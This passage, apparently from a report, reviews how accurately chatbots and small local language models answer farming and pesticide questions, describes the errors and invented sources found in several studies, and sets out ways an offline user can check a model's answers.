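GROW's comparison of ChatGPT's score to a D− is too harsh, because the score is not the share of correct answers. A chatbot whose answers were all "good" would get only 67%. ChatGPT averaged 1.8 points per answer, a little below "good".

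Answers about herbicide labels were much worse. The general chatbots scored 19% to 33%, so their average answer was "fair" at best. ExtensionBot scored 43%. These figures probably come from very few questions. They would fit a test of seven questions worth 21 points in total, with ExtensionBot getting 9 points and the others 4 to 7. ExtensionBot's lead over the best general chatbot would then be two points, which could easily be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why all four scored so low.

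Most of the label answers were incomplete rather than plainly wrong. When asked whether farmers can use the herbicide clethodim against grasses in alfalfa, all four systems correctly answered yes. But none covered all the important qualifications, such as that some grasses survive it and that mixing it with certain products makes it less effective. None told the user to read the label. A farmer who acted on one of these answers might have wasted the spray without breaking any rule.

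John Wallace of Penn State found a clearer error. He asked DeepSeek whether metribuzin would control pigweeds that had become resistant to atrazine. The answer was yes, with metribuzin described as a "key alternative mode of action". But both herbicides belong to the same group and block the same part of photosynthesis, so the pigweeds may also survive metribuzin, depending on how they became resistant. The mistake is easy to miss because switching to a herbicide that works differently is standard advice for resistant weeds.

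Michael Flessner, another tester, suspects that old labels contribute to the errors. Many versions of a label stay online after the manufacturer replaces them, but only the one on the jug applies. A local model has a similar problem even without web access, because it can blend several editions of a label into one answer.

The chatbots also differed in how easily a user could check their answers. ExtensionBot consistently linked to its sources, Gemini did so about half the time, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek rarely did. Wallace couldn't find the source of Gemini's claim that resistance causes only one in ten herbicide failures. A local model answering without access to documents has no source to link to, and if asked for a reference, it may give one that doesn't exist.

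GROW's testers often got different answers when they repeated a question, so the exact ranking means little. They concluded that chatbots should perhaps be only a first step in looking for help, especially with complicated questions and any question about a label.

### Ten questions about cucumbers

Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026) describes a similar but less formal review. An adviser asked eight AI systems ten questions about growing cucumbers, covering diseases, pesticides, nutrients and general growing practices. The adviser then rated the answers for accuracy and usefulness against the university's own recommendations.

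The free version of Gemini and xAI's Grok 3 did relatively well. Others gave answers that were incomplete, unclear or potentially harmful under Pennsylvania conditions. The article gives no scores and doesn't quote the harmful answers, so readers can't tell how serious they were.

The article also recommends Tilva, a tool Penn State launched in January 2026 that answers only from selected extension publications and government resources. That design is reasonable for local questions, but the article reports no score for Tilva on the same ten questions, and Penn State has an obvious interest in its own product. The article advises people to consult the label before using a pesticide, even if they use Tilva.

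### Why other tests give much higher scores

Agronomists working with the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), a project funded by the Gates Foundation, judged language models' answers much more favourably. AIEP supported five AI advisory services for small farmers in Kenya and Bihar. To compare models, the agronomists prepared 114 questions and answers, some based on common questions among nearly 29,000 from users. They then rated the models' answers for correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, practicality and clarity. Collis and colleagues report that the ratings were very high, with no statistically significant differences between the models.

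AI AgriBench, a benchmark led by the University of Illinois, has similar results. Its developers had a language model write questions and answers based on American extension publications. More than 20 agronomy professionals then reviewed nearly a thousand pairs, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking*, and 416 went into the test. Three language models score the answers. In the benchmark's published results, *AI-AgriBench*, over half of the systems scored above 90% for accuracy and several scored above 95%.

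Chatbots scored 95% on one farming test and 19% to 33% on part of another. Newer models may explain some of the gap, but the questions were also very different. The subject does not explain the gap, because AI AgriBench includes weeds and the models did well on every topic.

The first version of AI AgriBench leaves out questions about which seed or product to buy and any that depend on data from a particular farm. Its developers also told the model that wrote the questions not to refer to specific regions. The remaining questions test general knowledge, such as how to work out how much nitrogen a soil needs. That is worth testing, but it excludes most of the details that made Wu's question difficult. For this reason, *KrishokChat* (2026), a Bengali benchmark, tests general farm knowledge separately from chemical dosage advice.

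AIEP's agronomists also found it hard to write nontrivial questions that had one correct answer regardless of context. Questions chosen because they have clear answers tend to be easier than the ones farmers ask.

AI AgriBench also selected its questions in a way that helps the models. The developers kept the 416 pairs that every reviewer rated as good and dropped pairs on which reviewers disagreed, including 66 that some called good and others not good. This makes the answer key more reliable, but disagreement between experts often means that the right answer depends on the circumstances.

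The rating methods probably widened the gap. Three of AIEP's five criteria were relevance, practicality and clarity, and a well-written answer can score well on all three even if it gives the wrong dose. AI AgriBench's judges compare each answer with a reference of a few paragraphs, based on a short passage of a publication. If the passage doesn't mention that two products interfere with each other, an answer can omit this and still count as complete. GROW's weed scientists knew what was missing and took points off for it.

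AI AgriBench also tested some models on 146 questions from documents published after September 2024, which were too recent to be in those models' training data. The scores were close to the overall ones, so memorized text is unlikely to explain the high results. The best online models do seem to understand farming well in general, but these results don't show whether a 4B model on a phone does.

The two tests' results on retrieval also seem to conflict. On AI AgriBench, systems that first looked up farming documents, including ExtensionBot, were not significantly more accurate than the same models without the documents. On GROW's label questions, ExtensionBot came first. Both results make sense if a document helps mainly when the model lacks the fact in question. A leading model can explain how nitrogen works without looking it up, but it may well lack the current label of a particular herbicide.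 A small local model lacks more facts, so retrieval may help it more.

In a survey of more than 800 farmers who used the AIEP services, their willingness to recommend the services was well above the average for digital farming services. The main complaint was that answers were incomplete or not relevant enough. Of those who hadn't acted on the advice, half said that the supplies were unavailable or that they couldn't afford them. But satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, because farmers can be satisfied with wrong advice until they see its results, as Wu presumably would have been until July.

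### Training a model on farm facts

A general model that lacks local knowledge can be trained on it. Digital Green tried this for Bihar. Its experts checked and corrected answers to 11,966 questions from farmers, and the team split them into 110,723 short facts, about nine per answer. A typical fact is that rice needs a first dose of 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting.

Singh and colleagues then measured how well the models' answers matched the experts' facts. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that the model's answer contains. Precision is the share of the model's facts that match one of the experts'. The F1 score combines the two:

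F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A model gets a high F1 score only if its precision and recall are both high. The trained version of OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, for example, has an F1 score of 2 × 0.533 × 0.503 / (0.533 + 0.503), or about 0.518.

| Model | Where it can run | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | online only | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, trained | online only | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
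| Llama 3 8B | laptop | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | laptop | 15.1% | 84.3% | 25.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | laptop | 32.2% | 49.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | workstation | 35.7% | 38.4% | 37.0% |

Training nearly doubled GPT-4o Mini's recall, from between two and three of the experts' nine facts in a typical answer to between four and five. In a blind comparison of 308 pairs of answers, four agronomists preferred the trained model's answer 66% of the time. They had to choose one answer from each pair, so some of those preferences may have been weak.

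Precision fell by 11 points, but the model may not have made more false statements, because a true fact that the experts didn't mention also lowers precision. Singh and colleagues accept the trade-off because they consider leaving out a dose or a safety precaution riskier than adding something slightly imprecise. This is reasonable for general advice but not for choosing a pesticide. Wu's plan, for example, would have been much better without fomesafen.

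The most encouraging result comes from GPT-4o Mini, which runs only on OpenAI's servers, even after training. Llama 3 8B, which would fit on a laptop, hardly improved. It may be too small to learn the facts, but Singh and colleagues also mention possible technical causes, such as unsuitable training settings, so this one failure doesn't prove that training small models can't work.

Gemma 2 9B did better without farm training than Llama 3 8B did with it. Gemma's recall was more than twice Llama's, and its F1 score was about the same as the 39.6% scored by GPT-4o, a larger online model. Llama's answers were very short, which explains both its high precision and its low recall. So someone choosing a specialized local model should first find out which general model it is based on. The model behind SurviveV3, for example, is a close relative of the Llama model that barely improved here.

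More training data is not always better either. When Digital Green added less carefully checked material, some of it written by language models, GPT-4o Mini's F1 score fell to 33.0% with 62,000 examples, below the score of the untrained model. With 130,000 examples it rose to 52.7%, slightly above the result with the 12,000 expert-checked examples. A developer's claim to have trained a model on tens of thousands of farming questions is therefore not evidence of better advice unless it comes with a comparison to the untrained model.

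The trained model's average F1 score also varied by topic. It was 61% for irrigation and 56% for pests, but 45% for when to harvest, which depends on the variety and the weather. For when to harvest vegetables, it was only 23%. Pest advice may have scored well because it has a regular form, with a product, a dose and a date, and the experts' facts had the same form.

Singh and colleagues also looked for direct contradictions between the models' answers and the experts' facts on 200 pesticide questions. Their example of a serious contradiction is a tenfold overdose of the insecticide imidacloprid, 5 ml per litre of water instead of 0.5. The contradiction rate was 3.2% for the untrained models and 1.4% for the trained ones, whose answers a second model had rewritten with safety advice. These rates amount to about six and three contradictions, too few to show that training made the advice safer.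 Neither group had more than two dosage errors of over double the recommended amount.

A small model was good enough for the rewriting step. The team tried three models for turning lists of facts into friendly, readable advice, and the best was Gemma 3n E4B, which is small enough for a phone. It also raised the safety rating from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5. So a phone model may be better at explaining farm facts than at recalling them, which is a reason to give it the facts. Digital Green did not compare its trained models with retrieval, so the study doesn't show which works better.

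### With and without web access

A local model without a connection can't search the web. The closest study of how much this worsens its farming advice is *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection* (Wyckhuys, 2025). In mid-2025 Wyckhuys, an entomologist, asked two models about controlling nine major pests, weeds and plant diseases by methods other than chemical pesticides, such as predatory insects, fungi and plant extracts. The models were DeepSeek-R1 with web access and the free version of ChatGPT, which the study treats as having none.

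DeepSeek listed 1.6 to 2.4 times as many methods against the three insect pests as ChatGPT, and its stated number of publications consulted was 5 to 50 times as high. Its figures for how well treatments work were also more consistent. Treatments usually work less well in a field than in a laboratory, and DeepSeek's laboratory figures explained 84% of the variation in its average field figures, compared with 22% for ChatGPT.

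These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Each chatbot reported the publication count for its own search, and Wyckhuys concedes that invented material could explain DeepSeek's lead. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy either, because a chatbot that made up each laboratory figure and subtracted 15 points to get the field figure would look extremely consistent. When both chatbots gave a field result for the same method, their numbers were essentially unrelated, so at least one of them must often have been wrong.

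Both models also made up the claim that a parasite of silkworms controls the silverleaf whitefly, although there is no record of it affecting that insect. DeepSeek invented a whitefly virus and gave references for it. It also reported how well hedgerows had worked against a caterpillar in laboratory tests, although hedgerows can't be planted in a laboratory. ChatGPT did not mention predatory insects as a way to control the diamondback moth, a major pest of cabbages.

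The chatbots were more reliable about the general picture, correctly identifying many of the main methods and roughly how well they work. Wyckhuys therefore thinks such answers could be useful to farmers, with expert oversight, but less so to scientists who need exact data. The distinction is sensible, although a farmer who wants to buy a particular fungus also needs to know whether it affects the pest.

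The study shows that web access doesn't prevent models from making things up. The sesame case also suggests this, if the company's description of its app is correct. But the study can't isolate the effect of web access, because DeepSeek and ChatGPT are different models. That would require asking the same model the same questions with its web search on and off.

### When the model has the farm's data

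A field trial in Nebraska had a better outcome. Researchers entered ChatGPT-4o in a farm management contest run by their university, where it competed with experienced farmers on similar plots. They gave it data on soil, weather and past results, and it made decisions throughout the season. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that the model's plot was in the top third for yield and produced significantly more than the average farmer's.

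The AI used irrigation water less efficiently than average. It was also not among the best for profit, partly because of simple decisions about selling the grain, which it did not make. It did poorly when it lacked important information, such as current weather forecasts or the cost of irrigation.

This is one plot in one contest, but unlike most tests, it measured a harvest instead of rating a text. It suggests that a model with good general knowledge can give useful farming advice if it gets the details that most questions leave out. A person with a local model can supply many of the same details, including the crop, its growth stage, soil test results and what they have already applied. A small model may use them less well than ChatGPT did.

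The Nebraska researchers also sometimes changed the AI's recommendations, based on their own knowledge or new conditions in the field. The good yield was therefore partly due to their judgment, and a beginner who followed every recommendation might have had a worse harvest.

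## What can still be checked without a connection

Before spraying, Wu could have searched the web for fomesafen, looked up the manufacturer's current label or called the hotline. Someone with a local model and no network has fewer options. Researchers have tested several of the remaining checks on small open-weight models, though mostly with questions about names, dates and events rather than doses.

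### What going offline removes

The most obvious thing an offline user loses is a link to the source. An online chatbot that has searched the web can show the page it used, and the user can open it and read the dose in context. A user who is online can also run an ordinary search for the same dose, which takes a minute and doesn't depend on the model.

Recent changes also can't be checked offline. A manufacturer may recall a product or add a warning to its label after the local model was trained and the package in the cupboard was printed, and neither will include the change. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) built part of the test in *Retrieved but Not Read* from 62 clauses added to American drug labels after mid-February 2026, none of which would appear on a box of medicine from that January.

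Finally, users who are offline can lose quick help from a person. With internet access, they could send an expert a photo of a sick plant or a burnt connector in seconds. A phone call or text message may still get through without it.

Asking the model for a source doesn't replace these checks. A closed-book model produces a reference the same way it produces a dose, by continuing the text with likely tokens. Many texts about disinfecting water mention the CDC, so "according to the CDC" is a likely phrase whether the number before it is right or wrong. The reference may be real, real but about something else, or invented. An offline user can't find out which unless they already have a copy of the document, in which case they can check the instruction against it directly.

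Models will also supply sources for false statements. Walters and colleagues gave models a false claim and asked them to add a supporting citation. The models did so in 48 of 311 replies, even though they had search results to consult. A model without search results has even less information to check the claim against.

### The same models with and without search

The same study provides the clearest measurements. Walters and colleagues collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive, and asked the models whether statements about these facts were accurate. Half the statements gave the current fact and half the outdated one, so guessing would score about 50%. The scores exclude replies where the model declined to judge.

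| Model | Where it can run | Closed-book | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | laptop | 58.4% | 85.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | laptop with a lot of memory | 52.1% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | workstation | 45.7% | 77.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | workstation with a lot of memory | 51.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | online only | 54.6% | 89.6% |

(The open-weight models ran on servers for this test, but anyone can download them.)

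Without search, no model did much better than a coin toss, and the large models did no better than the small ones. This is expected, because a model of any size can't have learned facts that didn't exist during its training. The gains in the table are therefore close to the most that search can add. They apply to new information, such as product recalls and new pesticide rules, but not to instructions that haven't changed, such as how to boil water.

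Online search can add almost nothing to a model's accuracy on questions that people actually ask. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) took real users' factual questions from 2023 to 2025 and used an automatic fact-checker to score three online models' answers from 0 to 1. With search switched on, GPT-5.4 went from 0.890 to 0.896, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite clearly improved, from 0.867 to 0.916. It is the "Lite" version of its family, and Ceron and colleagues speculate that small models might benefit more from documents found online.

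*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) offers some support for that idea. It tested two small open-weight models on *TriviaRoomQA-French*, a set of French trivia questions. A search tool raised Qwen3.5 9B's score from 47% to 79% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 51% to 63%. Llama may have gained less because it writes worse search queries. SurviveV3 is based on the Llama model, so the result suggests that SurviveV3 lacks many facts that a search would find, but also that it isn't very good at finding them.

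Web search helps more with harder questions, even for leading models. The Decoder reports on HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

OpenAI published a comparison of its 2025 models on FActScore, a test that splits a long answer into single facts and checks each one. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, between 3.7% and 37.7% of the facts were wrong, depending on which of seven models wrote the answer. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers five of the seven, the range is 1.0% to 5.7%. Comparing these ranges exaggerates the benefit of browsing if the two missing models had the highest error rates without it. Even then, the average error rate for the other five would have fallen from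 5.5% to 3.0% with browsing.

Search doesn't remove all errors, though. A third chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, covers questions from ChatGPT's users. With browsing on, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.9% of the older GPT-4o's.

### Why a connection often goes unused

People who are online may rarely check answers either. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that, when Google showed an AI summary above its search results, they clicked on one of the summary's sources in only 1% of visits. Ceron and colleagues also cite two studies in which people trusted an answer more when the chatbot had web search. An unopened link can therefore make a wrong answer more convincing without making the error easier to catch.

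The models don't always open the links either. When GPT-5.6 Luna used its own search tool, it answered from the snippets in the list of results, without opening a page, 54% of the time. Given a fixed list of results, Qwen3 8B did so 76% of the time. Across all the models that Walters and colleagues gave this list, 6.4% of the snippet-only answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% of the answers for which the model had opened and cited a page. Snippets were especially poor for drug labels, containing the new wording for only 5 of the 62 label changes.

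Sources can also be wrong or out of date, like the EPA page that converts feet to metres incorrectly. In one of the study's examples, Luna named the wrong chief executive of PayPal five months after the company had changed chief executives, and cited an outdated article on PayPal's own website. Ceron and colleagues found that 63% to 77% of the rated sources the three models retrieved had a high credibility rating.

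Unhelpful search results can make a model less accurate. *SealQA* (2025) tested models on questions for which a web search returns conflicting or useless pages. Search lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 20.3% to 12.7% on facts that never change, but raised it from 3.1% to 12.5% on fast-changing facts. Search also doesn't reliably correct a mistake in the question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test of six online chatbots on same-day news. Many got over 90% of multiple-choice questions right but did much worse when a question's premise was slightly wrong. Someone who wrongly tells a chatbot that their bleach is the ordinary kind may therefore get the wrong dose whether or not the chatbot is online.

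A person who never opens a link therefore loses less by going offline than the table suggests. But for those who do, opening the link is a very good check. When models in Walters and colleagues' test gave an outdated answer and cited a page for it, the page contradicted the answer in 27 of 33 cases, so reading it would have exposed most of those errors. People who skip this check for a question about a film may still do it for one about floodwater, and they can't do it offline.

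### Asking the model to find the error

The easiest offline check is to paste the answer back into the model and ask what is wrong with it. StepBench, the wikiHow benchmark, has a similar task. Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step of each procedure with a step from another procedure in the same category and asked the model which step didn't belong.

Llama 3.1 8B found the wrong step 48.0% of the time, Qwen3 4B 49.7%, Qwen3 8B 51.5% and Qwen3 14B 56.9%. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B both scored a little over 57%, and turning on Qwen3 32B's reasoning step raised its score to 58.4%. The online model Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 71.1%. A random guess in a four-step procedure would be right 25% of the time, so even the smallest models did better than chance, but they still missed about half of the wrong steps.

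Procedure length affected strong and weak models differently. Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.5% on four-step procedures and 80.3% on those with nine or more steps, perhaps because more correct steps make the wrong one stand out. Qwen3 4B scored 51.1% with three steps but only 42.5% with seven or eight. The check is therefore least reliable for small models on long procedures, where an error is most likely.

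Real errors are probably harder to find than the ones in the test. A step from another procedure stands out because it is about a different job, like an instruction to bleed a radiator in the middle of a tap repair. A wrong dose differs from the right one by a single word, and "add two drops" fits into instructions for treating water even when the number is wrong. The model in the test also only had to locate an error, whereas a user doesn't know if there is one. A model that always names a suspicious step would score well on the test but raise false alarms about correct instructions.

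A model checks its own work with the same parameters that produced the error, and Rahmani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models had difficulty identifying errors in their own plans. If the model flags a step, that step is worth checking, since rereading a label takes little time. The user learns almost nothing about whether the instructions are correct if the model finds no errors.

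### Asking again

A model that doesn't have the answer may guess differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the three birthdays. Repeating the question can therefore reveal a guess. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues turned this into a measure called semantic entropy. Software asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates how spread out the groups are. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

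H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose someone asks ten times how many drops of bleach to add. "Two drops", "2 drops" and "add two drops per litre" all go into one group. If nine answers say two drops and one says four, the entropy is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47.

If a model is asked the same question ten times and four answers are 2 drops, three are 4, two are 8 and one is 10, the entropy is about 1.85 bits, and the model is evidently guessing. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0.

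On a phone, a user can run this check without the formula by asking the question five times, each time in a new chat so that the model can't see its earlier answers. Requesting only the number makes the replies quicker. The app also has to allow some randomness, because at a temperature of 0 the model always picks its most likely token, and the five replies will usually be identical whatever the model has stored. Rewording the question each time avoids this problem.

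In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) tested the underlying idea on ten open-weight models with 7B to 32B parameters. They asked each model about 100 recurring events in two years, repeating each question 150 times. Software converted every answer into a point in space, so that answers with similar meanings lay close together. For all ten models, the correct answers lay closer to one another than the wrong ones did.

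This supports asking small models the same question repeatedly, with some reservations. The points for right and wrong answers overlapped, so distance alone didn't separate them. Ricco and colleagues sorted answers accurately (F1 above 90%) after someone had marked 30 to 50 answers to the same question as right or wrong, but a user who could mark them wouldn't need the model. They also used base models, which haven't had the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and that training may change how much the answers vary.

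Most importantly, the study covers only questions that a model sometimes answers correctly. Ricco and colleagues left out the rest because they wanted to study cases where the model has the knowledge but doesn't always retrieve it. Farquhar and colleagues' method has the same limit. Neither can detect an error that the model makes every time.

Prestegaard-Wilson and Vitale (*Animal Frontiers*, 2024) tested cattle advice from three OpenAI models by asking whether 5 acres of land is enough for a cow and her calf. The right answer depends on rainfall, so they asked about a semi-arid county in Texas and a wetter one in Florida, 1,000 times per model. Accuracy ranged from 0.2% to 99.8%, according to the Extension Foundation's *What researchers and scientists say*.

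The foundation, which runs the rival ExtensionBot, summarizes this as 1,000 different answers to the same question. The figures suggest the reverse. On a yes-or-no question, an accuracy of 0.2% means the same wrong answer about 998 times out of 1,000. Someone who asked that model five times would get five identical wrong answers with probability

0.998⁵ ≈ 0.99.

The bleach question may well produce the same kind of error, with the model giving the usual "two drops" for 1% bleach every time. An answer that stays the same when the question is repeated could be a fact or a common mistake. Disagreement is more informative. At most one of several different doses can be right for the same bottle, so the user should treat the dose as unknown and not pick the most frequent number.

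Asking a question a couple of times may not be enough to reveal disagreement between the answers, either. One of GROW's weed scientists noticed that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers a couple of times before it gave a right one.

### Asking a second model

A different model has different parameters, so its errors should differ too. Li tested this on rare facts by measuring how often two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer. Pairs with the same underlying weights did so 30% to 55% of the time. For pairs from different developers, the median was zero and the average 2%.

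SurviveV3 and the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B are a poor pair for checking each other's answers, because SurviveV3 is a retrained copy of Llama. Two quantized files of the same model are also a poor pair. A Gemma and a Qwen model would be better. At 4 bits, two models of around 4B parameters take about 4 GB of storage, and the phone can run them one after the other.

Models from different companies don't always make independent errors. Li found several pairs of models from different developers that shared as many errors as closely related models do. Llama 3.1 70B shared at least 30% of its wrong answers with models from xAI, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. Li attributes this to many developers training on Llama's output in 2024, which is plausible but unproven.

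How much an agreement is worth depends on how hard the question is and whether there's a tempting wrong answer. Suppose that two models are each right with probability p, independently of each other, and that when both are wrong they give the same answer with probability s. The share of agreed answers that are right is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)² × s).

| Chance each model is right | Same answer when both are wrong | Agreed answers that are right |
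|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 99% |
| 60% | 50% | 82% |
| 20% | 2% | 76% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% |

Li's 2% comes from questions about years and names, which have many possible wrong answers. A bleach dose is different because both models tend to give the usual "two drops". For an unusual product, the last row may be the most realistic, and in that row, two models that agree are nearly always both wrong.

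Walters and colleagues also found that models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions where Luna had given an outdated answer in its own search test, the models with the fixed search results gave an outdated answer 13% of the time, compared with 5% on questions Luna had got right. These models had search results, but closed-book models trained on the same old labels probably share outdated information too.

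A second model would have helped with the cattle question. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave nearly opposite answers, so anyone who asked both would have noticed a problem, though they still wouldn't have known which answer was right. Repeating the question to either model alone would not have revealed the problem.

Small models are better at comparing an answer with a text than at judging it from memory. Cheung (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, gave two models with about 1.5B and 2.4B parameters a passage from a company's staff handbook, a question and a proposed answer, and had them judge the answer sentence by sentence. Telling correct answers from completely wrong ones was easy, and even the weakest method compared had an F1 score of 0.89. With partly wrong answers, such as the right opening hours on the wrong days, the best score was 0.81, while labelling every answer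 "correct" would have scored 0.67. Cheung also picked the cut-off that gave the best score on the same questions, so the scores are somewhat inflated. A procedure with one wrong dose is a partly wrong answer, which is the harder kind to detect. The check also requires a document on the device to compare the answer with.

### Asking how sure the model is

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be right. A user can read the confidence from what the model writes or from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens.

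The first method is easy, but "I'm 90% sure" is itself generated text. Walters and colleagues' closed-book test suggests that a small model's willingness to give a verdict can be weak evidence that the verdict is right. Each prompt stated a date months after the models' training had ended, and the models could reply that they were unable to verify a claim. A well-calibrated model would have done so for nearly all the claims. Qwen3 8B instead gave a verdict on about half of them and was right on 58% of those, while gpt-oss-20b gave one on about three quarters and was right on 52%.

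Giving a model the option to say it can't verify something still seems to help. Adding a fixed answer line with a "cannot verify" option reduced the rate at which Luna endorsed false claims by 17.5 percentage points compared with free-form replies. Luna was an online model answering without search, and the line may also have helped by requiring a clear verdict. But it is easy to end a question with "If you can't be certain of the dose for this exact product, say so."

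Token probabilities are harder to use because most people see only the text in their chat app. The probabilities also depend on wording. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one dose may split it between "two" and "2". A probability of 0.9 can also mean different things in different models. Cheung had to rescale the two models' scores before combining them because one tended to give higher probabilities than the other for the same answers.

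There seem to be no published results on how well local models' stated confidence matches their accuracy on doses or part numbers. A user could roughly estimate this beforehand by asking the model twenty questions that labels and manuals at home can answer, then noting the stated confidence and whether each answer is correct. If "very sure" appears with wrong answers as often as with right ones, the user can ignore the stated confidence.

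### Arithmetic, labels and small trials

The remaining checks don't involve a language model, so they don't share its errors. Each works for a particular kind of mistake.

Arithmetic catches mistakes in scaling. If a model says to use two drops of bleach per litre and then 20 mL for a 20-litre container, the two doses disagree. Forty drops are about 2 mL, so the second figure is ten times too high. For fertilizer, a recommendation of 60 kg per hectare comes to

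60 × 200 / 10,000 = 1.2 kg

on a plot of 200 square metres. An answer of 12 kg has a misplaced decimal point. Such errors are easy to find with a calculator, and it should be a real calculator instead of the model's own working.

Converting units can also expose a number that is impossible in practice. A recipe that says to bake a cake at 350 °C almost certainly means 350 °F, which is about 177 °C, and few home ovens reach 350 °C. But arithmetic can't show that the starting number is right. In Singh and colleagues' example of a tenfold overdose, 5 ml of insecticide per litre looks like an ordinary amount.

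Reading the label would reveal that overdose. The label gives the product's strength, the permitted crops or surfaces, the dose, and often what not to mix with it. It also applies to the exact product the user has, while a model's answer might not. If the two conflict, the label should take precedence, even when the model explains the difference well. Checking the crops listed on the fomesafen container would probably have been enough for Wu.

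However, many bottles of bleach have no directions for treating drinking water, and labels don't cover most improvised uses. The label on an old container may also lack recent warnings.

Asking what each step achieves can reveal a missing action. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of a plan by Llama 3.1 8B for making cake flour from ordinary flour, which involves sifting the flour repeatedly and then storing it. The original procedure replaces two tablespoons of the flour with cornstarch. A careful reader could notice that sifting doesn't change what is in the flour, even without knowing that cornstarch is the missing ingredient.

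A small trial tests the result directly. It works when failure would do little harm and show up quickly, as with paint on a hidden patch of wall, glue on an offcut or a cleaner on the underside of a cushion. Part of the material should stay untreated for comparison, because a beginner may not otherwise know what failure looks like. Wu's sesame was visibly dying the day after spraying, so a trial on a few square metres would very likely have saved the other 25 acres and delayed the spraying by only a day or two.

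A small trial can miss damage that appears slowly. Some herbicides take weeks to show their effects, and the man who ate sodium bromide noticed no useful warning signs for months. A trial is also unsuitable where a single failure can injure someone. Mixing two cleaners to see whether they react, or touching a wire to see whether it's live, is dangerous even as a small test.

### How people judge the answers

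All of these checks depend on the user having some doubt, and several experiments suggest that people doubt too little. Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that people who read language models' standard explanations overestimated how accurate the models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The automatic judge in Chang and colleagues' test of how-to instructions seemed similarly biased toward wordy procedures.

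Expressions of uncertainty can reduce overreliance on a model's answers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases like "it's not clear" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

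Hedging only helps if it shows the user which details to check first. If a model hedges every sentence, the user has no reason to check the dose before the stirring time. Never hedging is worse, and after the months of good advice that Wu received, the model's next confident answer would be even more persuasive.

Models also often leave out advice to consult someone else. Ceron and colleagues checked whether answers that offered guidance included suitable warnings or referrals to a professional. Three leading online models failed this test on 7% of factual questions but 21% of those that called for judgment or instructions, a group that includes procedures. The automatic judge missed about a quarter of the failures people had marked, so the true rates could be higher.

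Both experiments on trust used answers to questions, and neither had people carry out a procedure. In a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a real laboratory, with or without help from AI models from mid-2025. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

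The result shows that a good score on written questions needn't carry over to work done by hand. It doesn't prove that the models were useless, because a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, and newer models may do better. A person following instructions also has to recognize when a step has gone wrong and know what to do next, and someone using a local model in the field may have nobody else there to notice a mistake.

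## Keeping reference documents beside the model

Someone who saved the CDC's bleach table beforehand can check the model's dose against it, even with no connection and nobody to ask. Going offline makes answers harder to verify, and a saved page only partly fixes that because it doesn't change when the official one does.

Most of the tests below used open-weight models, including several that fit on a laptop, but the questions were mainly about farming, public health and general knowledge.

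### What to keep and how much space it takes

The most useful documents cover things the user owns or does, such as the manual for their washing machine, the label on each pesticide in the shed, the CDC's water page and the extension guides for their crops. Many are available as PDFs. A photo of a label also works if the small print is legible.

Kiwix, a free app that opens compressed copies of whole websites, offers broader coverage. Its *Catalog* (2026) includes Wikipedia, iFixit's repair guides, the US government's emergency site Ready.gov and the health site MedlinePlus. A companion tool, Zimit, can copy other websites. According to Kiwix, the app can also search the full text of the stored pages.

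According to Kiwix, a full copy of Wikipedia takes 119 GB, which some devices display as 111 because they count in units of 2³⁰ bytes. Each edition also comes in a version without pictures, which is about 75% smaller, and a version with only the introductions and fact boxes, which is about 95% smaller. iFixit's offline archive had more than 44,000 guides and 456,000 images when it was announced. The size for Ready.gov comes from a public download server at the German university FAU.

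| Collection | Size |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, complete | 119 GB |
| Wikipedia without pictures | about 30 GB (calculated) |
| Wikipedia, introductions only | about 6 GB (calculated) |
| iFixit | about 2.5 GB |
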